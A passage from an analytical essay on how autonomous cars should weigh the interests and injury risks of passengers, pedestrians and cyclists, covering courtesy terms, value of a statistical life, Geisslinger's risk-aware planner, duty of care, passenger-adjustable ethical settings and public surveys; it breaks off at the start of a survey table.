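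Recent research mostly uses the angle to describe or simulate human drivers. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates an angle for each vehicle and uses it to predict the vehicle's path, assuming that drivers' social preferences stay fairly steady over short periods. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) recalculates the angle from moment to moment, based on the two parties' motion. Its angles always lie between 0° and 90° because the task gives neither party any reason to harm the other. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to a congested bottleneck. It multiplies a driver's own delay by the cosine of the angle, and multiplies the marginal social cost, the increase in everyone's total cost when one more vehicle is added, by the sine.

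*Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* mentions work that also used the angle in the car's own decisions, combining it with reinforcement learning for encounters with pedestrians and for junctions without signals.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a system that generates traffic scenarios, replaces the single angle with separate settings for concern for oneself and concern for others. Its developers argue that one angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody, including himself. This distinction matters only when the reward includes something besides the two people's interests, such as getting to the destination, because otherwise halving both weights would leave every choice the same. With such a goal included, a driver with low weights on both people's safety will take risks that a selfish driver would avoid.

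The developers also point out that drivers usually can't see where others are going or how urgent their trips are. They therefore limit concern for others to things a driver can infer, such as safety and comfort. A car that follows this approach will treat someone rushing to hospital like someone out for a drive, unless it has another way of knowing that the trip is urgent.

The angle has two further problems as a way of setting a car's weights. First, it combines everyone else into a single "other". *SocialTraj*, for example, adds up the rewards of all the surrounding vehicles, so a separate rule has to decide how a cyclist compares with a lorry driver. Second, the angle depends on units, so it can express a tradeoff between people only after someone has put their rewards on a common scale. *SocialTraj* calculates it from the ratio of the two rewards, so doubling the numbers in the reward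 for others would move a driver from 45° to 63° with no change in their driving.

### The courtesy term

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, start from the car's effect on someone else. They add a term to the car's cost function that measures how much its behaviour increases another driver's cost. In simplified form,

cost = own cost + λ · (other's cost with this action − other's cost otherwise)

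In simulations, a car with a courtesy term in its reward function left more space when it merged in front of a human driver. The term also helped explain how real people drove in NGSIM, a set of recordings of American traffic. So some drivers seem to give weight to the trouble they cause, even to strangers.

The difficult part of the formula is "otherwise", the baseline for comparison. Suppose a car merges and delays the driver behind by 2 seconds. She is 2 seconds worse off than on an empty road, but 1 second better off than if a human driver had cut in more sharply and delayed her by 3. If the baseline is the same for every action the car is considering, it doesn't affect the choice, because it subtracts the same amount from each. It does matter if the term counts only losses relative to the baseline, because the car then gets no credit for making someone better off. With an empty road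 as the baseline, every second a pedestrian waits for the car counts against it, and the pedestrian probably sees it the same way.

### Money as a common scale

A courtesy term still needs a weight, λ, and researchers rarely have a principled way to choose it. When Knox and colleagues asked teams how they chose their weights, all eight that described their process had adjusted the weights or attributes by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

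One option is to express every attribute of a drive in money. The drive's utility would then be the change it makes to expected net profit, added up across all stakeholders. Payments between stakeholders cancel out. For example, a $15 fare costs the passenger $15 and brings the operator $15. For things without a price, designers could use willingness to pay, which is the most people would pay to gain or avoid them.

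Governments already put a price on the risk of death. Suppose a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. It applies to small risks spread over many people, and is not what someone would accept in exchange for their own life. Knox and colleagues cite the US government's figure for 2020, $11.6 million. The current figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, kept up to date). The department also uses a value of travel time (*Economic Values Used in Analyses*), so two of the most important attributes of a drive already have official prices.

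Measuring everyone's interests in dollars sets every λ to 1 per dollar, even if no one chooses the λ's explicitly. This gives more weight to the rich, because willingness to pay rises with income. Suppose a passenger would pay $60 to save an hour and a pedestrian would pay $10. Saving the passenger 8 seconds is worth 13 cents, and making the pedestrian wait 40 seconds costs 11 cents, so the car goes first. But those 40 seconds may matter as much to the pedestrian as to anyone else, and she would pay less to avoid them only because she has less money.

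The same thing can happen between countries. Suppose the value of a statistical life is $10 million in one country and $1 million in a poorer one. A one-in-a-billion risk of death then counts as 1 cent in the richer country and 0.1 cents in the poorer one. If taking the risk saves half a cent of electricity, the car takes it only in the poorer country. If it saves time instead, the car may well behave the same way in both, because people in the poorer country would probably also pay less to save time. A lower value of a statistical life changes the driving most when what the risk saves, such as energy or an imported spare part, costs about the same everywhere.

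Economists' argument for using people's own willingness to pay is reasonable when the person taking the risk also gets the saving. Someone with little money may prefer a cheaper ride to a slightly safer one, and a value set by richer people would overrule that choice. At a crossing, however, the passenger saves time while the pedestrian bears the risk, and the pedestrian never agreed to the exchange.

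A better approach is for a car to use one value for everyone's life. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gave a single figure of $9.6 million for the department's analyses, with a base year of 2015. A car could also use a common value for time, so that a second counted the same for the passenger and the pedestrian above. The department's figure still depends on income, because it is adjusted for growth in real incomes as well as prices. That is part of the reason it rose from $9.1 million in 2012. A common value within one country also leaves differences between countries, so a company that wanted to value lives equally everywhere would have to choose one figure for all its markets.

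Designers could also keep willingness to pay as the measure but give more weight to each dollar from a poorer person. This corrects for income in principle, but the car would have to estimate pedestrians' incomes, which would be intrusive and often inaccurate.

Interests can also be compared without money, so that nobody's income enters the calculation. In health economists' person trade-off method, people judge how many small benefits to different people would be as good as one large benefit to one person. If they judge that sparing twelve people a ten-second wait is as good as sparing one person a bad fright, each wait counts a twelfth as much as the fright. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the method assumes benefits to different people add up, so it can't also be evidence that they do.

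### An invented crossing

The numbers in this example are invented. A car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same time, and neither has legal priority. If one did, a rulebook might settle the matter first. If the car went first, its passenger would save 8 seconds, and the pedestrian would lose 6 seconds and face an added one-in-a-billion risk of death. Everyone's time is worth $20 an hour, and a statistical life is worth $13 million. So the passenger's 8 seconds are worth 4.4 cents, the pedestrian's 6 seconds are worth 3.3 cents, and the risk costs 1.3 cents. In the last row of the table, a driver waiting behind the car would also save 8 seconds.

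| Whose interests count | Value of going first, in cents | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | +4.4 | Goes |
| Passenger and pedestrian | 4.4 − 3.3 − 1.3 = −0.2 | Yields |
| Passenger, pedestrian and the driver behind | 8.9 − 3.3 − 1.3 = +4.3 | Goes |

The choice changes twice as stakeholders are added, even though the prices stay the same and everyone counts equally. A designer who considered only the passenger and the pedestrian would conclude that the car should yield, and might never notice that this conclusion depends on leaving out the traffic behind.

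The car's decision also depends on how much weight each person's interests get. With the driver behind included, the car yields only if the pedestrian's interests count at least 1.9 times as much as each of the others'. Someone might defend such a weight by arguing that she is the only one in danger, or that she is standing in the rain. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor the prices could show whether the weight was right.

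Counting one injury several times can change what the car does, as the example shows with slightly different numbers. If the pedestrian would lose only 4 seconds and nobody is behind the car, going first is worth 4.4 − 2.2 − 1.3 = +0.9 cents, so the car goes. Now suppose the designer also consults the passenger, who would hate to hit anyone, the manufacturer, who fears a claim, and the regulator, who wants fewer deaths. If each gets a 1.3-cent term for the same risk to the pedestrian, the total falls to −3.0 cents and the car yields. Because the reward now counts that risk four times, it values her life at $52 million, a figure nobody chose.

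Counting the same harm more than once can make the car less careful about other harms, because it inflates only the harms that companies and regulators also care about. A passenger's bruise from hard braking might appear in three terms of the reward function, for the passenger, the manufacturer and the regulator, while a cyclist's fright when the car doesn't brake hard appears in one. The car would then brake too little for the cyclist.

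Knox and colleagues give a similar example, in which a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs and so counts damage to the car twice. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to objects, and repairs, then dropping the repairs part because the repair-cost penalty already covers it. The same approach works for stakeholders. The pedestrian's death counts once, as a loss to her. The passenger's term covers only his distress, the manufacturer's only its repair and legal costs, and the regulator's only the cost of an investigation. Compensation cancels out because her family receives what the manufacturer pays. If $13 million then seems too little for a life, the designer can raise that figure openly.

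Even without double counting, adding interests together lets many small gains justify a larger risk to one person. If ten drivers were waiting behind the car instead of one, going first would save 49 cents' worth of time, and the car would go even if the pedestrian's risk of death were about 35 in a billion. Each of the drivers behind would still gain only 8 seconds. A longer queue would justify a greater risk, without limit, unless a separate rule for sharing the risk of injury capped what the car may impose on any one person.

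## How should the risk of injury be shared between passengers and people outside?

Every position a car takes in its lane, including the exact middle, divides risk between people, even when no accident is in sight. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car travelling between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. If the car keeps further right, the cyclist bears more of the risk. If it keeps further left, its passengers bear more, because they would be hurt more than the truck's occupants in a collision.

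Speed and following distance also affect who is at risk. A faster car saves its passengers time but hits anyone outside it harder. A car that follows closely endangers the people in front, but if it brakes sharply to open up a gap, it endangers the people behind. Krügel and Uhl (2024) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that simple rules like "hitting the brakes" cannot avoid the ethical questions about who bears the risk.

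### Probability times harm

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that calculates the risk to each road user. They define it as

Rᵢ = pᵢ × Hᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that person i is in a collision and Hᵢ is the harm the collision would do, from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 5 in 100,000.

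The harm estimate comes from American crash records and represents the probability of a serious injury. It depends heavily on how much each party's velocity changes in the crash. For party A in a collision with party B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed

where the m's are the two masses. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still. Her velocity changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. She also has no bodywork or seat belt to protect her, and in the crash data the same change in velocity did more harm to unprotected people. Against a heavy truck, the car's passengers are on the wrong side of the same formula.

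Geisslinger and colleagues left age, gender and other personal characteristics out of their harm estimate, partly to comply with the law in many countries. They also left out property damage.

### Inside the planner

Like the two-stage planners described earlier, this one generates many trajectories and drives the one with the best score. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The planner uses these predictions to calculate everyone's risk on each trajectory, then sets aside trajectories that are impossible or too dangerous before scoring the rest.

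The planner uses the highest value of p × H along the trajectory for each person, because the chances of a collision at successive moments are not independent. One drawback is that driving alongside a cyclist for several seconds can get the same score as passing her in an instant.

A trajectory is too dangerous if its risk exceeds a fixed maximum. The invented crossing had no such maximum. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum, the car stays behind her, however much time its passengers would save. If every available trajectory exceeds it, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the maximum should come from a social consensus, and do not propose a value.

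The cost of a permitted trajectory is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost has four terms, where n is the number of road users the car has detected, including itself:

| Term | How the planner calculates it | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Least total risk, J_B | Average of everyone's R | The lowest risk overall |
| Equality, J_E | Average gap between two people's R, over all pairs | Similar risks for everyone |
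| Worst off, J_M | The largest H, raised to a power γ | Avoiding the gravest possible injury |
| Responsibility, J_R | Sum of rᵢRᵢ, divided by n | Less weight for those responsible for the risk |

In the version in Geisslinger's thesis, they combine as

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks the worst-off term, which would otherwise dominate because it leaves out the probability of injury. rᵢ ranges from 0 to just under 1 and measures a person's responsibility for the risk. People can be responsible because they broke a traffic rule, had room to avoid the collision, or simply are in a heavy vehicle that endangers others.

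Together, the first and last terms give each person's risk a weight of 1 − rᵢ, which plays the same role as λᵢ in the earlier sums. If a pedestrian runs out against a red light and the designers set her r at 0.4, her risk counts at 60 per cent of its full value in these terms. Since r never reaches 1, they always give the car some reason to protect her. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility is hard to judge, since someone who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing for her life.

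Averaging over road users also makes one person's risk count for less against the passengers' lost time when more people are around, even if those people are at no risk. Suppose a trajectory puts only a cyclist at risk, and the car has detected nobody else. If eight other drivers then come into view, all at no risk, n rises from 2 to 10, and both the total-risk term and the equality term fall to a fifth of what they were, while the penalty for lost time stays the same. Adding up the risks instead of averaging them would fix this for the total-risk term.

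### When total risk and the worst off disagree

In another invented example, a car on a narrow one-way street is about to pass a cyclist on its right, with a stone wall on its left. It can keep its line, or slow down and move towards the wall. Moving over makes hitting the cyclist less likely and less harmful, but the car may scrape the wall and hurt its passenger. The chances and risks in the table are per 100,000 passes.

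| Option | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its line | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Slow down and move over | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 9 | 0.5 |

A car that minimises total risk stays on its course. A car that protects the worst-off person moves over, because this reduces the severity of the worst injury it could cause from 0.8 to 0.5. A car that equalises risk also moves over, because this narrows the gap between the two people's risks from 8 to 3.

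The full formula favors moving over to protect the cyclist here. Geisslinger's thesis uses weights of 0.53 for total risk and 0.12 for equality, so the two terms add up to 0.53 × 4 + 0.12 × 8 = 3.1 for keeping the line and 0.53 × 4.5 + 0.12 × 3 = 2.7 for moving over, where lower is better. The worst-off term, with a weight of 0.35, also favors moving over.

Now suppose the street is wider and the chance of hitting the cyclist if the car keeps its line is only 1 in 100,000, with everything else unchanged. Her risk from that option is then 0.8. The worst-off term still favours moving over, because it depends only on the harm, not its probability. Yet moving over would raise the passenger's risk from 0 to 6 and the cyclist's from 0.8 to 3, so it is worse for both of them, even though the term is meant to protect the cyclist.

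A better version would minimise the largest individual risk instead of the largest harm. The car would then move over on the narrow street, where doing so reduces the largest individual risk from 8 to 6, and keep its line on the wider one, where that risk is 0.8 if it stays and 6 if it moves over.

Equality used alone can also lead to very bad choices. In one of Geisslinger's examples, the first option is certain to cause two people the worst kind of harm, while the second gives one of them a 10 per cent chance of slight harm and keeps the other safe. The first option scores better on the equality term because both people's risks are the same.

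### Simulated results

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner, with all its weights equal, in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared its 100 highest risks for each group of road users with those of a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Their planner's risks to the car itself were about the same as the selfish planner's, but its risks to everyone else were lower, especially to pedestrians and cyclists. The standard planner did worst for every group. The simulated crashes were weaker evidence for their planner, since harm to people outside the car was similar with their planner and the selfish one.

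Geisslinger's thesis repeats the comparison with the survey weights given above. Compared with the selfish planner, harm to the car's occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to everyone else fell by 0.84, so the total fell from 15.54 to 15.21. The greatest possible harm to one person counts as 1, so the net benefit across 2,000 scenarios was about a third of that. Harm shifted from people outside to the occupants, as expected from the design, but a few more or fewer crashes could change the size of the shift considerably.

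He also tested three of the terms separately. Minimising total risk gave the lowest total harm, 14.90. Equality gave the lowest harm to pedestrians and cyclists, 0.89, compared with 1.50 for the full planner. Protecting the worst off produced the highest individual risks of the three, which might be expected because that rule ignores probability.

The other road users in these simulations followed fixed courses and never reacted to the car. The researchers therefore left out the responsibility term, which is meant to depend on how people behave towards each other. When the Technical University of Munich (2023) announced the work, the planner had run only in simulation, and road tests were still to come.

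Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner's ethical basis. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that some of the principles had been taken out of context and could directly oppose each other. The street with the wall shows that the principles can conflict. That alone is not a reason to reject the planner, since people's moral views also conflict. But it means that the planner's ethical choices depend largely on the weights.

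Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in front of her. Its sensors may show a safe gap, but she did not see it coming and could easily react dangerously. Their planner therefore also estimates how well other road users can predict what the car will do. It can minimise the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two.

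They ran these three settings in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, using the average raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Minimising only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently protecting the others much better. The researchers chose by hand how uncertain the other drivers were, and those drivers again did not react, so the results depend on these assumptions. But they suggest that a car can make people outside considerably safer with a modest increase in risk to its passengers, and that ignoring the passengers altogether is a mistake.

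### How much the passengers should count

On the narrow street, the disagreement comes down to one number. If the passenger's risk has a weight of λ and the cyclist's a weight of 1, moving over is better when

3 + 6λ < 8

which means that λ is below about 0.83. A car that counts both people equally keeps its line, and so does one that favours its passenger. A car that gives the cyclist slightly more weight moves over.

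Counting everyone equally means minimising total harm, which already gives pedestrians and cyclists considerable protection because they are so easily hurt. One of the best-known objections, from the philosopher Patrick Lin, is that such a car might steer into a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, since the first is more likely to survive. In ordinary driving the effect would be subtler. If a helmet lowered the estimated harm from 0.8 to 0.5, the car would have less incentive to leave its wearer room, so she would lose some of the safety it gave her. Designers can avoid this by leaving helmets out of the harm estimate, but the car would then no longer minimise expected harm exactly.

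There is a good argument for giving the passenger less weight. She chose to travel by car and benefits from it, while the cyclist gets nothing from the car's presence and is in danger only because of it. Geisslinger and colleagues make the related point that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. They assign a small responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle, however well it is driving.

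But people choose risks to different degrees. A cyclist also chose to use the road, and a child in the back seat did not choose the trip. People in an oncoming car accepted the general risks of traffic, but not the risk of this car moving towards them. The argument from choice therefore supports giving passengers somewhat less weight, but not a weight near zero, which fits Tolksdorf and colleagues' results.

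Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, considers a case in which a car could expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. Someone who supports favouring passengers might argue that people are entitled to put their own safety first, and that a passenger has entrusted hers to the car. Most people would forgive a driver who swerved to save herself and hit someone else.

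The argument for favoring passengers is more convincing in an emergency than as a rule for ordinary driving. A driver who swerves has no time to think, whereas a company decides months in advance that its cars will pass every cyclist a little closer. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner reduced harm to its occupants by 0.51 and increased harm to everyone else by 0.84, about 1.6 times as much. Passengers also walk and cycle, and when they do, other people's selfish cars would put them at greater risk.

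### Duty of care

Another approach avoids weighing people's risks against each other. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) bases this approach on American traffic law. Co-author Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who worked with collaborators at Ford, said in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* that the project began with the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law applied to automated driving.

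Drivers in the United States owe every other road user a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to injure them. The law doesn't require drivers to produce the best overall outcome. D'Amato and colleagues conclude that a self-driving car must meet its duty to each person separately, and may not breach its duty to one person to help another.

They turn this into three zones around the car. The outermost is the comfort zone, and the car can respond smoothly to anyone beyond it. The middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks an imminent collision. Normally the car keeps everyone outside the comfort zone and obeys the traffic code. If it can't do both, it gives up comfort first.

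If a collision is imminent, the car first looks for a way to avoid it within the traffic code. If there is none, it may break the code, for example by crossing a double yellow line, as long as this brings nobody else into the duty-of-care zone. The justification is the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse breaking a law when there is no other reasonable way to prevent a greater and immediate harm. If the car can't avoid the collision either way, it brakes and steers as hard as it can without endangering anyone new, even if it still hits the person in front.

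D'Amato and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes around him. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit him.

One advantage of this rule is that the car never has to decide whose life is worth more. Another is that people who were not part of the conflict can rely on not being drawn into it. The rule also requires less prediction than minimising harm does. In 2022, D'Amato and colleagues judged that no system could accurately predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead.

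The rule can also greatly increase the total risk. Suppose that staying in the lane means a 90 per cent chance of a harm of 0.8 to the pedestrian, a risk of 0.72. Swerving would avoid the pedestrian but pass too close to an oncoming car, with a 5 per cent chance of a harm of 0.2 to the one person in each car, a combined risk of 0.02. Under the rule, the car must stay in its lane, even though the risk is 36 times as high. D'Amato and colleagues admit that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome. Their rule becomes harder to defend as the car's estimates become more reliable.

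A duty of care also doesn't remove the need to divide risk in ordinary driving. The size of the duty-of-care zone can depend on speed, weather and whether the other person is in a vehicle. A designer who requires 1.5 metres around cyclists instead of 1 metre moves risk away from them, perhaps towards oncoming traffic. In *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes accepts that translating reasonable care into engineering terms leaves developers some freedom.

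Many trajectories will also keep everyone outside the zone, and the duty of care does not rank them. On a street wide enough for the car to meet the duty on both sides, it still has to choose how close to pass the cyclist. Designers could use the duty of care to set minimum distances, and a function like J_risk to choose among the trajectories that keep those distances. This would give each person some protection and let the car reduce risk further where it can.

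### What people choose

In a representative survey in Germany, Krügel and Uhl showed people interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and asked how a self-driving car should drive, whereas surveys about these cars often ask who should die in an unavoidable crash. People's preferences differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions. According to Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl concluded that people would accept a higher risk of collision, even for themselves, so that fewer people would be involved in an accident.

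Avoiding risk to people outside the car differs from minimising total risk. Suppose one position in the lane exposes only the passenger to a risk of 5 in 100,000, while another exposes the passenger and a cyclist to 2 in 100,000 each. The second has the lower total, but someone who wants to avoid endangering people outside the car would choose the first. D'Amato and colleagues' rule against drawing new people into a conflict reflects a similar concern, although they derive it from the law.

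In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to eight countries, asking nearly 11,000 people how far to one side of its lane a car should drive. Views on how to weigh the probability and severity of an accident were very similar across countries. Cyclists did not differ significantly from other people, though they might have been expected to favour themselves.

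Geisslinger used a survey to ask people more directly about the principles in his planner. Each of the nine questions offered two options, and each option gave the probability and severity of harm for two people. He excluded participants who had answered too quickly, which left 247. On average, their answers implied a weight of 53.5 per cent for reducing total risk, 34.7 per cent for protecting the worst off and 11.7 per cent for equality.

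Some combination of the three principles fitted all nine answers for 80.6 per cent of participants, compared with about 7 per cent if people had answered at random. But participants differed widely in how they weighted the principles, and most were young, male and German. They also judged the options as outsiders with nothing at stake, and people who approve of a rule as outsiders may still prefer to buy a car that puts them first.

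## Who may set the weights: the passenger, the maker, the public or the law?

People who would rather buy a car that puts them first will probably set it that way if allowed. Whether they should be allowed to depends on which numbers they would set. In the earlier sum, wₖ = Σ λᵢ vᵢₖ, a passenger is the best judge of her own v's, such as how much she minds hard braking compared with arriving late. But the λ's determine how much each person counts, including the cyclist beside her. She has no special knowledge of how much the cyclist should count, and she benefits from setting the cyclist's λ low.

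### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagined a control that would let passengers decide how their car treats them in an unavoidable crash. The simplest version has three settings: altruistic, impartial and egoistic. A finer version turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position x is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of another person's. If the car must either swerve and endanger its passenger or go straight on and endanger someone else, it swerves when

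x · P(passenger dies) < (1 − x) · P(other person dies)

Suppose swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. With the knob at 0.6, the passenger's weighted risk is 0.30 (0.6 × 0.5) and the pedestrian's is 0.36 (0.4 × 0.9), so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70 per cent, the pedestrian's weighted risk would fall to 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

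The argument for the knob is partly legal. A driver who kills someone to save her own life may be able to plead necessity, but a programmer probably could not, because she is in no danger. Letting the passenger choose returns the decision to someone whose life is at stake. Contissa and colleagues also expect people to accept self-driving cars more readily if they can choose a setting that fits their moral views and change it as needed, such as when a child is on board.

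If driverless cars are much safer than human drivers, personal ethical settings could save lives by getting more people to use them. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* gives this some support. It reports that, in a survey in the UK and Japan, any single compulsory setting attracted fewer potential buyers than a driverless car with no setting specified. But the survey relies on people's guesses about what they would buy, and robotaxi passengers don't buy the car.

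The main objection to letting passengers choose the setting is that pedestrians have no say in it. At a selfish setting of 0.95, the car would hit and certainly kill a pedestrian rather than take a 10 per cent chance of killing its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and think each legal system should limit how selfish the setting can be. They also expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, which would discourage some people but let those who can afford it pay to put others at greater risk.

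The knob would matter more if its setting also applied to ordinary driving. On the narrow street with the cyclist and the stone wall, the car moves over only if the knob is below about 0.45. If a passenger turned it up to 0.3 or 0.4, the car would still give the cyclist room, but if the passenger chose 0.6 with a rare emergency in mind, the car would pass closer to cyclists every day.

### The case for one compulsory setting

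The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that letting people choose the weights would leave everyone worse off, because it creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but when everyone acts selfishly, they all do worse than if nobody had. The table shows how this could work, using invented figures for one woman's yearly risk of dying in traffic, per 100,000.

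| | Everyone else's car is impartial | Everyone else's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Her car is impartial | 2 | 4 |
| Her car is selfish | 1 | 3 |

Whatever other people choose, a selfish setting lowers a passenger's risk by 1. Everyone faces the same choice, so they all choose selfishly and end up with a risk of 3 instead of 2. Bracanović reports in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that Gogoll and Müller expected even people who began with a moral setting to switch once they saw others taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller concluded that the government should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

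Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises an example of three people in two cars, in which personal settings lead to 1.5 expected deaths and a compulsory setting leads to 1. These numbers fit a case in which one car holds one person, the other holds two, and only one car's occupants can survive. If both cars are set to protect their own occupants and chance decides who survives, an average of 1.5 people die. If both are set to minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. Someone equally likely to be in any of the three seats has a 1-in-2 chance of dying when the cars protect their own occupants and a 1-in-3 chance when they minimise deaths.

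The example works because everyone in it is equally likely to be in any seat, which is not true of real people. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner added about 1.6 times as much harm to everyone else as it spared its occupants. If every car switched to it, the average person would lose, but someone who faced less than about 60 per cent of the average risk from other people's cars would gain. She might travel in a heavy car and never cycle. Self-interest gives her no reason to accept a common setting. The better argument for a common setting is that it is unfair to let her decide how much the people outside her car count.

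Bracanović objects to both personal and compulsory settings. He argues that personal settings would mostly be selfish, while a compulsory setting would replace people's own moral judgment with the state's and sacrifice some people for others without their consent. He proposes that cars have no rules for choosing one life over another. A designer could follow this advice in a crash dilemma, for instance by having the car brake, but it doesn't address how to divide risk in ordinary driving.

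### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla drivers can already choose between driving profiles, though none is described as an ethical setting. In October 2025 the company added the slowest profile, Sloth, and the fastest, Mad Max. Tesla claims that Mad Max offers "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, as quoted in Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

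Choosing a faster profile would be like raising the weight on the passenger's time in a weighted sum, but the extra risk falls partly on other people. A car going 10 per cent faster carries 21 per cent more energy into a collision, and each additional lane change requires someone else to react. A profile affects every trip, whereas the ethical knob might never matter in a car's lifetime.

The US road safety regulator asked Tesla for information after drivers reported that cars in Mad Max mode were exceeding speed limits. It also said that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2025). Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Tesla vehicles over reports of traffic violations and crashes. The regulator had also intervened in 2022, when Tesla issued a recall to disable a feature that let more than 50,000 cars roll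 through junctions without stopping completely (Insurance Business, *Tesla under scrutiny as it slips out 'Mad Max' driving mode*).

The driver's responsibility for the car is a reasonable argument for letting her choose its driving profile, as long as she is supervising the car and can override it. A passenger in a driverless taxi does not supervise it and cannot override it, so the argument does not justify letting her decide how fast the taxi passes a pedestrian. She could still choose between a smoother ride and a quicker one when the difference affects only her.

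The Dutch vehicle authority gave Tesla's system provisional approval on 10 April 2026. Electrek (2026) notes that the approval covers driver assistance under constant human supervision. By early May no other EU country had followed, according to evmagazine.eu's *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*. The European version appears to let drivers set a maximum speed and an offset to it, instead of choosing from the range from Sloth to Mad Max, according to reports InsideEVs cites from people who had ridden in the cars.

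A regulator can check a maximum speed more easily than a driving style, but a maximum speed does not guarantee that the car obeys the law. The Finnish transport agency Traficom says that the system may adjust its speed to surrounding traffic when the speed limit it detects is uncertain or inaccurate, and that this departs from current law.

### What makers have reason to weigh

Manufacturers have a practical claim to set the weights. They know what their software can do, can test how changing one weight affects the rest of the driving, and can correct a whole fleet at once. When something goes wrong, there is also one company to hold responsible, instead of thousands of passengers with different settings.

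Competition gives carmakers a reason to favour passengers. Contissa and colleagues expect that makers who choose a fixed setting will protect the passenger, because the passenger decides which car to buy or rent. A maker that gave pedestrians more weight than its rivals did would lose sales, while the benefit would go to people who may never be its customers.

Liability gives the company a reason to protect pedestrians, but the resulting weight depends on what the company expects to pay, not on a judgment about how much pedestrians should count. Suppose an injury does $100,000 in harm to a pedestrian, and the company expects to pay $60,000 in half of such cases. Its expected cost is $30,000, so a company that cared only about money would give the injury a weight of 0.3. If it instead expected a 1-in-10 chance of a $5 million verdict, its expected cost would be $500,000 and the weight would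 be 5.

Wording can affect this risk. Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny* quotes the insurance broker Gallagher, which called the mode's name "the language of a nuclear verdict", meaning an exceptionally large jury award. A published weight of 0.8 on pedestrians' injuries would look even worse in court, even if competitors' cars gave those injuries less weight. This may be one reason companies say so little about their weights.

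Some makers deny that they choose between people. After reports that Daimler's cars would put their occupants first, the company said it had made no such decision, according to Autohub. Autohub also reports Daimler as saying that neither programmers nor automated systems are allowed to weigh human lives against each other. Daimler said it would implement what the law and social acceptance allow. Those are sensible limits on a company's discretion, but many weightings could satisfy them.

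### Surveys and votes

The public includes nearly everyone a car might endanger, so it has a better claim than passengers or makers to decide how much each person counts. But people's answers depend on whether they are judging a rule or choosing a car. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan showed this in 2016 with six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. The results below come from the reprint of their paper in Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*. The numbers are ratings on a scale up to 100, except for the percentages and the points in the fourth survey.

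| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
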